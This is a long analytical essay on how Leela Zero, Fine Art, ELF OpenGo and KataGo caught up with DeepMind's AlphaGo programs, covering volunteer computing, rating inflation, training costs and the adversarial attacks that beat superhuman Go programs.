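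David Fotland, who was developing a commercial Go program, thought the figure reasonable but asked how long the network would take to train. Pascutto replied that the training time was small by comparison. His card could do the 1,000 training steps between DeepMind's test matches in about four and a half hours, but a 400-game test match would take it eight and a half days. *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* confirms that programs of this type spend most of their computing time on self-play. The work therefore suited volunteers, whose computers could play separate games without communicating with each other.

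The 1,700-year estimate is for an exact repeat of DeepMind's longer run. A superhuman program needed much less computation. The three-day run used 4.9 million games and a network half as deep. On Pascutto's assumptions, one card would need about 145 years to repeat it, if halving the depth halves the time.

People on the mailing list also suggested ways to start smaller. Álvaro Begué proposed a network with 20 blocks and 128 channels, which he reckoned would cut the computation by a factor of about eight. Pascutto added that 400 playouts per move might be enough, which would cut it by a further factor of four. Together these changes would reduce the 1,700 years to a little over 50, but they would also weaken play by an amount nobody could predict. Pascutto also noted that the early work would not be wasted if the project kept its games, because it could later train a larger network on them.

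Pascutto expected about ten people to help, or 80 with a lot of luck. With that many volunteers, the unreduced job would still have taken between 20 and 170 years.

### How the volunteers' system worked

The public run began on 10 November 2017. A volunteer with a suitable graphics card downloaded a program called AutoGTP and started it. The system then repeated these steps:

1. AutoGTP contacts the project's server and obtains the current best network and the settings for a game.
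2. The volunteer's computer plays the game, with the network guiding both sides. For each position it records the same information that AlphaGo Zero learned from.
3. AutoGTP uploads the game and starts another. Volunteers can stop by closing the window.
4. The project trains a candidate network on the games it has collected.
5. The candidate plays the current best network in a test match like AlphaGo Zero's, with about 400 games and a threshold of roughly 55%. If it passes, volunteers use it for their next games.

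From Leela Zero 0.10, the server could give volunteers test matches as well as self-play games. That version also checked each graphics card for incorrect calculations, which DeepMind was less likely to have with its own uniform chips.

The networks grew during the run. The first had one block and eight channels, far too small to play well but very quick to run. The last had 40 blocks and 256 channels, the size of DeepMind's largest. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper on the later program KataGo, Wu (2020) estimates that the computation per evaluation is proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels. By this measure, a network with 6 blocks and 128 channels needs about one twenty-seventh as much computation as one with 40 blocks and 256 channels. A small network therefore needs much less computation to learn basics such as how to capture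 stones.

Many more people joined than Pascutto had expected. The forum thread *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released* (2017) gives "100 contributors and counting" on 15 November. About a week later, 288 clients, or running copies of AutoGTP, were producing 2,383 games an hour, about 57,000 a day. In April 2018 Pascutto told Xinhua that about 500 people connected each day, with never fewer than 200 at once. These may be counts of clients rather than people, as one forum member was running four clients on a single computer.

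At 57,000 games a day, the project would have needed about 17 months to play 29 million games. But each client then took only about seven minutes per game, compared with 31 minutes in Pascutto's calculation, because the networks were still small. Each game took more computation as the networks grew.

Even with this many volunteers, Leela Zero was probably several hundred times slower than DeepMind, Pascutto told Xinhua. He said AlphaZero had used about 5,000 special chips, each about as fast as four high-end graphics cards. Five hundred volunteers running high-end cards all day would have been only 40 times slower than the equivalent 20,000 cards, so his estimate implies that the typical volunteer had a much slower card or ran it for only part of the day.

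### Why the project's own ratings are a poor guide

Leela Zero's website graphed its progress by adding up the rating gains from successive test matches. By May 2018 the total had risen by around 11,000 Elo. If this were a true measure of strength, Leela Zero would have improved by more than twice AlphaGo Zero's published rating.

A forum member called Vargo tested the calculation in the thread *LZ's progression* (2018). Between 22 April and 14 May, eleven networks in succession had passed the test, mostly by winning between 54% and 59% of their games. Multiplying the odds from these matches gave the last network a 93% chance of beating the one that preceded the series, a lead of about 460 Elo. When Vargo played the two networks against each other, the newer one won 78 games and lost 22, which corresponds to a lead of only 220 Elo. Chance could explain some of the shortfall, but even a true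 winning rate of 85%, about the highest that fits the result, means a lead of only 300 Elo.

The test inflates the gains. Among the many candidates tested, some that are only slightly better than the current network reach the required 55% through luck. One participant guessed that most of the networks that passed would actually win about 52%. When Vargo repeated the test match of network 144, which had passed with 54.84%, it scored 52.35%. Another cause, according to Spight in *LZ's progression*, is that players have different strengths and weaknesses, so a network can learn to exploit its predecessor's faults without improving as much against other opponents.

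Most of the improvement was still real. In quick matches against network 70, the original random network lost all 200 games and network 140 won 198 of 200. But the graph cannot show when Leela Zero reached professional level or overtook another program, which can be judged only from games against outside opponents.

### From random play to beating professionals

| Date | Milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
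| 10 November 2017 | Public run begins from random play | First network |
| By 5 February 2018 | At least strong amateur | Chinese press reports of near-professional strength |
| By 9 April 2018 | Professional | Wins against Chinese professionals online |
| By 24 May 2018 | Probably superhuman | Pascutto's own judgement |
| After mid-May 2018, date uncertain | Stronger than ELF OpenGo | Wu's matches between networks |
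| 15 February 2021 | Run ends | Server shut down |

Leela Zero played extremely badly in its first days. In *Leela Zero + AutoGTP for Windows released*, a player called splee99 looked at one of its games and asked whether it knew that a group with one eye is dead. An eye is an empty point that a group surrounds, and a group normally needs two to be safe from capture. The program had to discover this because it follows from the rules but isn't one of them. Another member noticed that Leela Zero had at least begun to place its stones near each other.

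Pascutto told the European Go Federation that Leela Zero went on to overtake his older program, Leela, then all other publicly available Go programs, and then beat a professional, but he gave no dates. Chinese press coverage from 5 February 2018 described it as close to professional strength, so it had reached strong amateur level by then, less than three months into the run, and may well have done so earlier.

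The first well-dated evidence of professional strength is a Xinhua report of 9 April 2018, five months after the run began. The Go platform Yike had arranged games between Leela Zero and professionals, and the program had "crushed many of them", including Chinese national champions. Xinhua doesn't give the scores or time limits, and adds that the program made some very amateurish mistakes. Pascutto thought such mistakes were more noticeable in Leela Zero because nobody had programmed in human knowledge to fill the gaps. On 28 April, Leela Zero finished third in the tournament in Fuzhou, behind PhoenixGo and Fine Art.

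The date when Leela Zero became superhuman is harder to establish. On 24 May Pascutto told the European Go Federation that he was sure it had surpassed humans. He had a stake in the program's success, and no public match comparable to AlphaGo's against Ke Jie confirms his claim. But the claim is plausible, because the program was already beating strong professionals in early April, and Vargo's match suggests that it gained around 200 Elo between mid-April and mid-May. A player equal to it in mid-April would have won only about one game in four against the mid-May version.

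### Bugs and borrowed games

According to Wu, bugs slowed Leela Zero's learning during the first 10–15% of its run. He doesn't identify them or estimate the delay. The release notes for version 0.6, published within two weeks of the start, list a bug that made the program weaker in the endgame than intended and another that could make it freeze when there were few legal moves. These may be among the bugs Wu means. Such bugs harm self-play training by spoiling the games that later networks learn from.

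Leela Zero was open to the public, and people sometimes uploaded wrong data. SAI, a later project based on Leela Zero's code, therefore requires its volunteers to log in.

In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, its own replication, which it had trained for about two weeks on 2,000 GPUs. The two programs could run each other's networks, so Leela Zero's volunteers could use Facebook's network to generate games. Wu reports that Leela Zero trained on data from ELF networks at various points, which probably made it learn faster.

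Leela Zero was now partly learning from a stronger teacher, much as the original AlphaGo had learned from human players.

The effect seemed immediate. Four networks passed the test between 22 April and 2 May, then six between 4 and 9 May. Forum members connected a sharp upturn in the rating graph with the arrival of ELF. But the project changed another setting at about the same time, apparently the temperature used in choosing moves, so ELF may not explain all of the improvement. The gain also didn't show up immediately in games against ELF itself. Network 132 had lost 93% of its games to Facebook's network, and network 136 lost 94%, although the test matches between networks 132 and 136 suggested an improvement of 150 Elo.

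Pascutto told the European Go Federation that Facebook's results had also given the project a good idea of where it would end up, and that weaknesses in ELF had led the developers to make changes for handicap games.

In *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, a talk summary, Pascutto says that Leela Zero replicated the earlier research. This is a fair description of the project's first six months. The wins against professionals reported on 9 April came before Facebook's release, so they show that volunteers could get from random play to professional strength by following DeepMind's paper. After early May, the project also benefited from Facebook's computing power, so its later strength did not come from a fully independent replication.

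### Overtaking ELF OpenGo, and the end of the run

In May 2018 Leela Zero was still about 480 Elo behind Facebook's network, which won 94.2% of its games against the best Leela Zero network of 9 May. Vargo hoped Leela Zero would catch up in three or four weeks, but his forecast relied on gains that his own match showed to be inflated a few days later.

Leela Zero eventually overtook ELF. Wu tested a series of its networks, up to number 225, against Facebook's final ELF network and found that the last several were well ahead. Each side had 1,600 playouts per move. Leela Zero's network had 40 blocks to ELF's 20, so each playout took it about twice as long on the same hardware. Its lead would have been smaller with equal thinking time.

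Wu doesn't say when Leela Zero overtook ELF. In *Accelerating self play learning in Go*, an article on the technology blog of the trading firm Jane Street, he writes that Leela Zero took more than a year to reach top levels. That would mean November 2018 at the earliest, though "top levels" need not mean stronger than ELF. The matches in his paper used Leela Zero 0.17, the final release, which came out on 4 April 2019.

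The project shut down its training server on 15 February 2021, after three years and three months, and its website now directs visitors to KataGo and SAI. It left behind the program, its networks and most of the games, all free to use. Pascutto had put the networks and data in the public domain. Some developers used his code while training was still under way, including a group that adapted it for chess in early 2018 and started the project now known as Leela Chess Zero.

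## How long the delay was, by different measures

Fine Art's engineers began work after DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui. Leela Zero's volunteers began almost two years later, after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The two delays therefore have different starting points and can't be given as a single figure.

The length of the delay depends on which DeepMind program the rival had to match and what counts as matching it. It also depends on whether the delay is counted from when DeepMind achieved a result, announced it or published a paper about it. Rivals needed about a year to equal AlphaGo's public victories, and the public waited about two years for a superhuman program that anyone could download. The delay was usually only three to seven months when counted from DeepMind's papers.

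### What counts as a match

Two programs are equally strong if each wins about half the games when they play each other. No rival could run this test against AlphaGo, so the best available date for when one matched it is the day a rival first had results that made equal strength likely.

Some writers set a stricter standard for catching up. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) claims that attempts to replicate AlphaGo "really went nowhere" until AlphaGo Zero removed the need for hundreds of thousands of expert games. This is wrong about playing strength, because Tencent's Fine Art, which learned partly from human games, was regularly beating world champions eight months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. But Tencent kept Fine Art private, so the claim is more reasonable if a replication has to be something other people can download and check.

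Facebook met that stricter standard on 2 May 2018, when it released the code and weights for ELF OpenGo. Tian, Ma and colleagues, in *ELF OpenGo* (2019), call it the first open-source program to convincingly demonstrate superhuman play. But Facebook had changed the code while the network was training, so nobody could repeat the run. The team later trained a new network from scratch that was about 150 Elo stronger, and described the process in February 2019. Requiring a repeatable training run could therefore put the delay after AlphaGo Zero at 16 months.

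### The intervals

| Program to match | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 9 October 2015: last game against Fan Hui | 4 September 2016: Fine Art's eighth straight win against Ko Reibun | 331 | 10.9 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 27 January 2016: announcement and paper | 4 September 2016: same result | 221 | 7.3 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 15 March 2016: last game against Lee Sedol | 14 February 2017: Fine Art begins its 13–0 run against Ke Jie | 336 | 11.0 |
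| AlphaGo Lee | 15 March 2016: same game | 19 March 2017: Fine Art wins the UEC Cup | 369 | 12.1 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 15 March 2016: same game | 2 May 2018: Facebook releases ELF OpenGo | 778 | 25.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 January 2017: 60th online win and announcement | 17 January 2018: Fine Art gives Ke Jie two stones and wins | 378 | 12.4 |
| AlphaGo Master | 18 October 2017: AlphaGo Zero paper, which also describes Master | 17 January 2018: same result | 91 | 3.0 |
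| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 7 April 2017: *Nature* receives the paper | 2 May 2018: Facebook releases ELF OpenGo | 390 | 12.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 18 October 2017: announcement and paper | 2 May 2018: same release | 196 | 6.4 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 18 October 2017: announcement and paper | No demonstrated match | – | – |

The months are days divided by 30.44, the average length of a month.

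Fine Art's run against Ke Jie is better evidence that it had matched AlphaGo Lee than the UEC Cup, where it played only other programs. The run is also stronger evidence of Fine Art's strength than the 4–1 score in Seoul is of AlphaGo Lee's. Fine Art had probably reached AlphaGo Lee's level by February 2017, but five games are too few to measure that level precisely, since a 4–1 score is consistent with any true winning rate from about 28% to more than 99%.

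The comparison with Master is less direct because Master won 60 even games and never gave a professional a handicap in public, while Fine Art's best results came from handicap games. A program that wins 30 of 34 games after giving professionals two stones should win nearly all its even games, so Fine Art was plausibly as strong as Master. It may have reached that level before January 2018, since it was already giving handicaps in summer 2017.

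The 26-month interval ends with the release of ELF OpenGo, when the public could obtain a superhuman program. It doesn't show when a rival first reached AlphaGo Lee's strength, because ELF OpenGo was probably much stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The interval would be about the same without Facebook's release, because Tencent released PhoenixGo nine days later.

For comparison, the research institute Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open language models were about four months behind closed ones. The nearest equivalent in Go is the six and a half months between the AlphaGo Zero paper and ELF OpenGo. However, researchers can give open and closed language models the same tests because companies sell access to the closed ones, whereas nobody outside DeepMind could test AlphaGo Zero. Measuring only the gap between open and closed models also leaves out closed rivals, which in Go would mean ignoring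 Fine Art.

### The lead that outsiders couldn't see

DeepMind kept the win over Fan Hui secret for more than three and a half months, and AlphaGo Zero for longer. *Nature* received the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues on 7 April 2017, and outsiders learned of the program on 18 October, 194 days later. When Master beat Ke Jie in May, DeepMind had already written up a program that learned without human games.

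Some results in the published paper may date from after the April submission, because researchers often add experiments while a journal reviews their work. The 40-day run could have been one such addition. But AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm were older than the submission. Master already used both when it appeared online at the end of December 2016, more than nine months before rivals could read about them.

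Counting from the achievement measures how far ahead DeepMind was, while counting from the paper's publication better measures how quickly others could copy a method they knew about. For the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, Facebook's ELF OpenGo arrived almost 13 months after the paper was submitted, and for half of that time Facebook could not have known there was anything to copy.

Rivals also had unpublished programs, which can make them look slower than they were. Facebook released its network at the start of May 2018, soon after training it in April. Only Tencent knows when each version of Fine Art first reached the strength it later showed in public.

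### Comparing programs that never met

DeepMind never entered AlphaGo in a tournament against rival programs or released the weights of any version, and it retired the program after the Ke Jie match. In his slides *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, Tian summed up the AlphaGo series as "Impressive Results, No code, No model". Outsiders have had to estimate AlphaGo's strength from its games against people, from ratings that link programs through shared opponents, and from the games DeepMind published.

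Facebook's test against professionals was unusually careful. ELF OpenGo played five games against each of four players ranked between 3rd and 30th in the world, and won all 20. It ran on one GPU and took 50 seconds per move, enough for about 80,000 playouts. The professionals had unlimited time, and Facebook offered them significant bonuses for winning. Most games lasted three to four hours, so a lack of thinking time can't explain the professionals' losses, though it might explain Master's wins in fast online games. ELF's estimate of its chances of winning sometimes fell suddenly, for example when it misread a ladder, but the professionals couldn't keep the advantage.

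A perfect score against people sets only a minimum for a program's strength, so it can't rank programs that never lose to them. A program with less than an 86% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 320 Elo, would win 20 in a row less than 5% of the time. ELF's 20 wins therefore imply a lead of at least about 320 Elo, and Master's 60 wins imply at least 500. ELF could still have been as strong as Master, stronger, or a couple of hundred points weaker.

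Games between programs don't have this ceiling. ELF beat the Leela Zero network of 25 April 2018 by 980 games to 18, a lead of about 700 Elo. But neither program had played AlphaGo, so the result doesn't show how close ELF was to DeepMind's programs.

Ratings added up from a chain of matches are an unreliable measure of ELF's progress, as they are of Leela Zero's. Tian and colleagues got higher ratings from the same training run when they sampled its networks every 25,000 training steps instead of every 50,000. The chained ratings also didn't show a decline in play between steps 300,000 and 400,000, which they found by comparing all the sampled networks with each other. An outsider therefore can't place a rival on DeepMind's scale by adding up gains from a separate training run.

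Thinking time also affects a program's strength. Doubling ELF's playouts added about 200 Elo, although the gain shrank at high playout counts when ELF played Black. At that rate, a rival with eight times as many playouts would gain about 600 points, more than the published gap between Master and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. A claim that two programs are equal is therefore incomplete without the hardware and thinking time each one had.

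Published games record AlphaGo's moves directly, and a later program can check them for mistakes. The accuracy of the check depends on the strength of that program, which will count a good move as an error if it isn't strong enough to evaluate it correctly. The games also can't show how AlphaGo would have answered a different opponent.

### Has anyone equalled the 40-day AlphaGo Zero?

Nobody has demonstrated that a rival program matched DeepMind's at Go. Tian and colleagues describe ELF OpenGo as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block programs, which are AlphaZero and the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. They make no such claim about the 40-block version of AlphaGo Zero, which beat Master 89–11.

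KataGo and the last Leela Zero networks were stronger than ELF. In one of Wu's matches, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF with equal playouts, a lead of about 70 Elo. This shows that one replication had overtaken another, but not whether KataGo had matched the 40-day AlphaGo Zero, because the strength gap between ELF and that version is unknown.

Later versions of KataGo probably passed AlphaGo Zero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that the KataGo network they studied in 2022 had more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, about 30 times as much as the version that beat ELF. A large further gain in strength is therefore likely, but this doesn't show when KataGo drew level, and nobody can play the two against each other without AlphaGo Zero's weights.

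### Beating a superhuman program without playing well

The programs in these comparisons were superhuman against opponents who played normally. In 2022 Wang and colleagues showed that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, lost almost every game to an opponent trained to exploit it.

They trained this opponent, called an adversary, with a procedure similar to AlphaZero's. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but had no access to the weights.

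The first successful adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well and won on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the corrected version.

Researchers trained a new adversary against the corrected version of KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't reflect the danger until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 playouts per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than humans. With 10 million playouts per move, which can take more than an hour on a fast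 home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle because they place every player on a single line from weak to strong. This also limits the indirect comparisons with AlphaGo, because a program can have a very high rating and still lose badly to an opponent outside the group that produced the rating.

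People can use the ring attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo account on KGS. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones. Other players have since repeated the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, SAI and Fine Art.

Nobody can try the attack on AlphaGo, but there is some indirect evidence that DeepMind's programs had weaknesses too. According to Wang and colleagues, Timbers and others trained an adversary against a private replica of AlphaZero, and it won 65% of games when the replica used 800 playouts. The attack doesn't change the intervals in the table, because the professionals who faced these programs between 2015 and 2018 didn't know about it. But those intervals measure how long rivals took to become superhuman against ordinary strong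 play, which doesn't mean that people could never beat them.

KataGo's developers began training it against the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested the defence against new adversaries. One used a larger, oblong ring to win 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo had 65,536 playouts per move. Another used an unrelated trick to win 91% of games against a December 2023 network with 512 playouts per move. In this trick, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing.

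The same researchers also trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 playouts. A newly trained adversary won 81% at 512 playouts, using less than 5% of the computation used to produce the defended KataGo. This new adversary won only 4% at 4,096 playouts, so the training had made KataGo harder to attack, though still vulnerable.

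Tseng and colleagues also tested whether convolutional networks were at fault, since these combine information from small areas of the board and might therefore misjudge a large ring. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals when given enough playouts, but lost 78% of its games against an adversary adapted to it. They therefore suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

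## The case that computing power set the pace

Leela Zero needed about six months of training on volunteers' computers to become superhuman. Facebook later trained its final ELF OpenGo network by much the same method on 2,000 GPUs, and it was superhuman after nine days. This contrast is the best argument that computing power determined how quickly rivals caught up. AlphaGo Zero's method was public from October 2017, but few had the computing power to generate millions of self-play games.

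Researchers were making this argument at the time. Julian Togelius, who works on game-playing AI at NYU Tandon School of Engineering, praised AlphaZero's algorithm but pointed out that it needed 5,000 TPUs, the school reported in *DeepMind’s Go playing software can now beat you at two more games*. Tian and colleagues, who built ELF OpenGo, called that many TPUs "an unattainable level of compute for the majority of the research community".

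### Why self-play costs so much

The time a single chip would need to generate the training games is the product of four numbers:

$$\text{time} = \text{games} \times \text{moves per game} \times \text{playouts per move} \times \text{time per evaluation}$$

The last number is small, but each evaluation requires a lot of arithmetic. A 20-block network has 40 main layers, and each layer combines 256 channels into 256 new ones, using a 3 by 3 patch around each of the board's 361 points. That requires 256 × 256 × 9 × 361, or about 213 million, multiplications per layer and about 8.5 billion for the whole network.

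AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games with 1,600 playouts per move. Silver and colleagues report that a move took about 0.4 seconds, which is 4,000 evaluations per second. This appears to be the speed of a single TPU, because AlphaZero evaluated 16,000 Go positions per second on a machine with four. If a game lasts 250 moves, one TPU would need:

$$4{,}900{,}000 \times 250 \times 1600 \times \frac{1}{4000}\text{ s} = 4.9 \times 10^{8}\text{ s} \approx 15.5\text{ years}$$

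Tian gives the same 15.5 years in his slides, but for one GPU. Facebook's ELF team used Nvidia's V100, a data-centre processor, and each one played about one move per second with the same network size and number of playouts. At that speed, a single V100 would take 39 years to play the 4.9 million games. Pascutto reached his estimate of 1,700 years by the same calculation, but for DeepMind's longer run and a slower card.

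The assumed 250 moves per game is probably too high, because programs resign hopeless games. AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours on 5,000 TPUs, or 29 seconds of TPU time per game, enough for about 146 moves at its reported speed. The same calculation for ELF OpenGo gives 138 moves. At 145 moves per game, the three-day run would take 9 years on one TPU or about 23 years on one V100.

DeepMind never published how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's games, but these figures allow an estimate. Doing 9 years of one TPU's work in three days takes about 1,100 TPUs, and doing 15.5 years of it takes about 1,900. The 40-day run had six times as many games and a network twice as deep, and would have needed a similar number of TPUs.

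Cutting the number of playouts would save money, but Wu explains that with too few, the search seldom departs from the network's first choice, so the network has little to learn from it. He cites informal experiments suggesting that the best number for learning which moves to play is not far from AlphaZero's 800.

The first AlphaGo avoided most of this computation. It generated 30 million games to train its value network, but it picked each move with one evaluation and no search. At 250 moves per game, that comes to 7.5 billion evaluations, compared with nearly 2 trillion for AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games. Learning without human games therefore took much more computation, even though it made Go programs simpler.

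### Training hardware and match hardware

A program can play a match on much less hardware than it was trained on. AlphaGo Zero played on one machine with four TPUs, after self-play training that probably used a thousand or more. AlphaGo Fan, however, played on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, and DeepMind had trained its networks on 50 GPUs.

Running a trained program on more hardware during matches brought modest gains. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo gained 250 Elo from running on 176 GPUs instead of 8. *Learning to Play* notes that AlphaGo used a lot of computing power both in training and during tournaments. By 2018, however, the computing power needed during tournaments no longer prevented rivals from competing. ELF OpenGo beat Taiwanese professionals 27–0 with only 2,000 playouts per move, which take a single V100 GPU little more than a second.

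The cost that could hold a rival back was therefore the cost of training:

| Run | Chips playing games | Chips training the network | Length | Games | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaGo | Not published | 50 GPUs | 29 days | 30 million, without search | About 4 GPU-years, training only |
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | Not published | 64 GPUs | 3 days | 4.9 million | About 9–16 TPU-years (estimate) |
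| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | Not published | Not separately published | 40 days | 29 million | About 110–180 TPU-years (estimate) |
| AlphaZero, 2017 paper | 5,000 TPUs | 64 TPUs | 34 hours | 21 million | About 19 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero, 2018 paper | 5,000 TPUs | 16 TPUs | 13 days | – | About 178 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo, final run | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 8 V100 GPUs | 16 days | 20 million | About 88 GPU-years |

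Each total is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run. The estimates for AlphaGo Zero use games of 145 to 250 moves and assume that doubling the network's depth doubles the time per evaluation. The first AlphaGo's 29 days cover three weeks of training the policy network, a day of reinforcement learning and a week of training the value network. Generating its 30 million games would add about one GPU-year.

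In every run with published figures for both jobs, far more chips played games than trained the network. Facebook's final ELF run used 2,000 GPUs to play games, 250 for each GPU that trained the network. It generated about 13 new games for each training step, and Tian and colleagues found that learning suffered when this number fell much below ten. Extra training GPUs would not have helped, because they would have used up games faster than the 2,000 GPUs could replace them.

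### Three figures for AlphaZero

Wu puts AlphaZero's Go training at about 41 TPU-years, which doesn't match either of DeepMind's papers. The figure corresponds to 5,000 TPUs running for three days, the length of AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. In December 2017, Silver and colleagues reported 34 hours of training for AlphaZero. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported 13 days in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

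The two papers seem to describe different training runs. Both runs had 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours in the first and after 30 hours in the second. The second run used 178 TPU-years of computation, about nine times the first run's 19, but its final program won 61% of games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, compared with 60% for the first. A rival therefore did not need 178 TPU-years to reach that level. Even 19 may be more than the minimum, since the first run passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours on 5,000 TPUs, which is less than 5 TPU-years.

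These are the costs of DeepMind's method as published. Wu's own program, KataGo, later surpassed ELF OpenGo with 1.4 GPU-years of training.

### Why a TPU-year is not a GPU-year

Wu's estimate for ELF OpenGo is 74 GPU-years. It is lower than the 88 in the table because Facebook took its final network from a point two or three days before the run ended. The 74 can't be compared directly with AlphaZero's 41 because the two runs used different chips.

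Estimates of how many GPUs equal one TPU vary widely:

| Basis of the estimate | GPUs per TPU | AlphaZero's 41 TPU-years in GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's comparison with a Titan V graphics card | About 1 | About 41 |
| Reported self-play speeds of AlphaGo Zero and ELF | About 2.5 | About 100 |
| Pascutto's estimate | 4 | About 160 |
| Facebook's comparison from a public benchmark | About 8 | About 330 |

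The Titan V used the same chip design as the V100, so DeepMind's comparison should also apply to Facebook's GPUs, although Silver and colleagues warn that the architectures are not directly comparable. The second estimate reflects the speed each team achieved in practice, which also depends on its software. Tian and colleagues ran 32 game-playing processes on each GPU so that it could evaluate up to 128 positions at once, but estimated that it still reached only about half the speed of a TPU.

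The ratio of eight is the least relevant to self-play because it comes from a test of how fast chips train an image-recognition network. AlphaZero played its games on first-generation TPUs, which could run networks but not train them. A ratio between 1 and 2.5 seems most likely. By Wu's figure, AlphaZero would then have used between 41 and about 100 GPU-years, and ELF OpenGo's 74 is in the middle of that range.

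TPUs were also harder to obtain than GPUs. Google designed them for its own data centres and did not sell them. It kept the first generation to itself and began renting the second to outside customers in February 2018, four months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Until then, anyone else who wanted to repeat the experiment needed GPUs, which could be bought or rented, but the quantity required was an obstacle. At an illustrative price of $3 per hour for each V100, a single run of 74 GPU-years would cost about $1.9 million, assuming nothing went wrong.

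### Facebook's test of the argument

ELF OpenGo is the best test of the computing-power explanation because Facebook had hardware on roughly DeepMind's scale but, like every other rival, had to work from the published papers. If a shortage of chips was the only obstacle, Facebook should have finished within weeks.

The team was small, with seven authors on the Tian and colleagues paper, but it built on earlier work. ELF OpenGo reused the code for the rules of Go from DarkForest, Facebook's earlier Go program, which Tian had written. It also used ELF, a general platform for training game-playing programs, which Tian and others at Facebook had published in 2017.

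Tian's slides date the start of the project to around January 2018. The program first reached amateur level, then improved quickly, and by April the team had a prototype strong enough to play professionals.

The prototype had 20 blocks and 224 channels, slightly narrower than DeepMind's networks. This version won all 20 games against the top professionals Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, running on a single V100 and without searching during their turns.

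ELF's prototype beat Leela Zero 980–18, with both programs given 50 seconds per move. Leela Zero's network at the time had 15 blocks and 192 channels, so each of its evaluations needed a little over half as much computation as ELF's. ELF still won easily after about four months of work, while Leela Zero had been training for five and a half. This is what one would expect if computing power set the pace.

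The prototype is poor evidence of what the training required, however, because nobody could rerun it. The team had changed the code during training and mixed the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero procedures, and Tian and colleagues declined to give further details.

The nine days come from the separate final run, which started from random play with fixed code and a full-sized network. It matched the prototype's strength after about a million of its 1.5 million training steps. Tian and colleagues infer from its results against the prototype, rather than from new games against professionals, that the final network was superhuman. The inference is reasonable, given the prototype's large margin over human players.

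Nine days on 2,000 GPUs is 49 GPU-years, so a single V100 would have needed about 49 years to do the same computation. Tian and colleagues thought that half as many training steps might have given similar strength, but even that was far beyond a hobbyist's means in 2018.

### Why it still took Facebook months

Facebook released ELF OpenGo on 2 May 2018, 196 days after the AlphaGo Zero paper. If the project began on 1 January, it started 75 days after the paper and took 121 days. One successful training run to superhuman strength needed nine days of computing, about 5% of the total delay and 7% of the project's length.

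Much of the rest went into making the system work. The team first copied AlphaGo Zero's procedure, in which all the machines played with the same network and switched together when a better one passed its test. This worked poorly on Facebook's hardware. A self-play game took around an hour, because each GPU ran many games at once, but the training machine produced a new network every 10 to 15 minutes. When the server replaced the network, the GPUs abandoned their unfinished games and started again.

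AlphaZero's procedure let games continue and used the newest network for the next move. After switching to it, Facebook generated more than five times as many games on the same GPUs, an increase that would have required 8,000 more GPUs with the original system. In a small test, the team trained one network by each procedure for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero version won all 100 games between them.

Mistakes took time to find too. The team once accidentally gave the part of the loss function that trains move selection 1/362 of its proper weight. The program still reached amateur dan level before its progress almost stopped, so the early results would not have revealed the error. Another time, the network rescaled the signals between its layers using out-of-date averages, which weakened its play until the team recalculated them after every 1,000 training steps.

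In the final run, the network overestimated White's chances early on, so Black resigned too soon and the training games became one-sided. The system corrected this by sampling equal numbers of Black and White wins.

A defender of the computing-power explanation can reply that finding mistakes also takes computation. If a fault appears only after days of training on hundreds of GPUs, a group with less hardware will find it later and can test fewer fixes. Facebook also may not have had all its GPUs throughout. Tian's slides list 300 to 2,000 GPUs for the first version of the system, and with 300 the nine-day run would have taken 60 days. Computing power could therefore explain much more than 7% of the time Facebook spent on the project.

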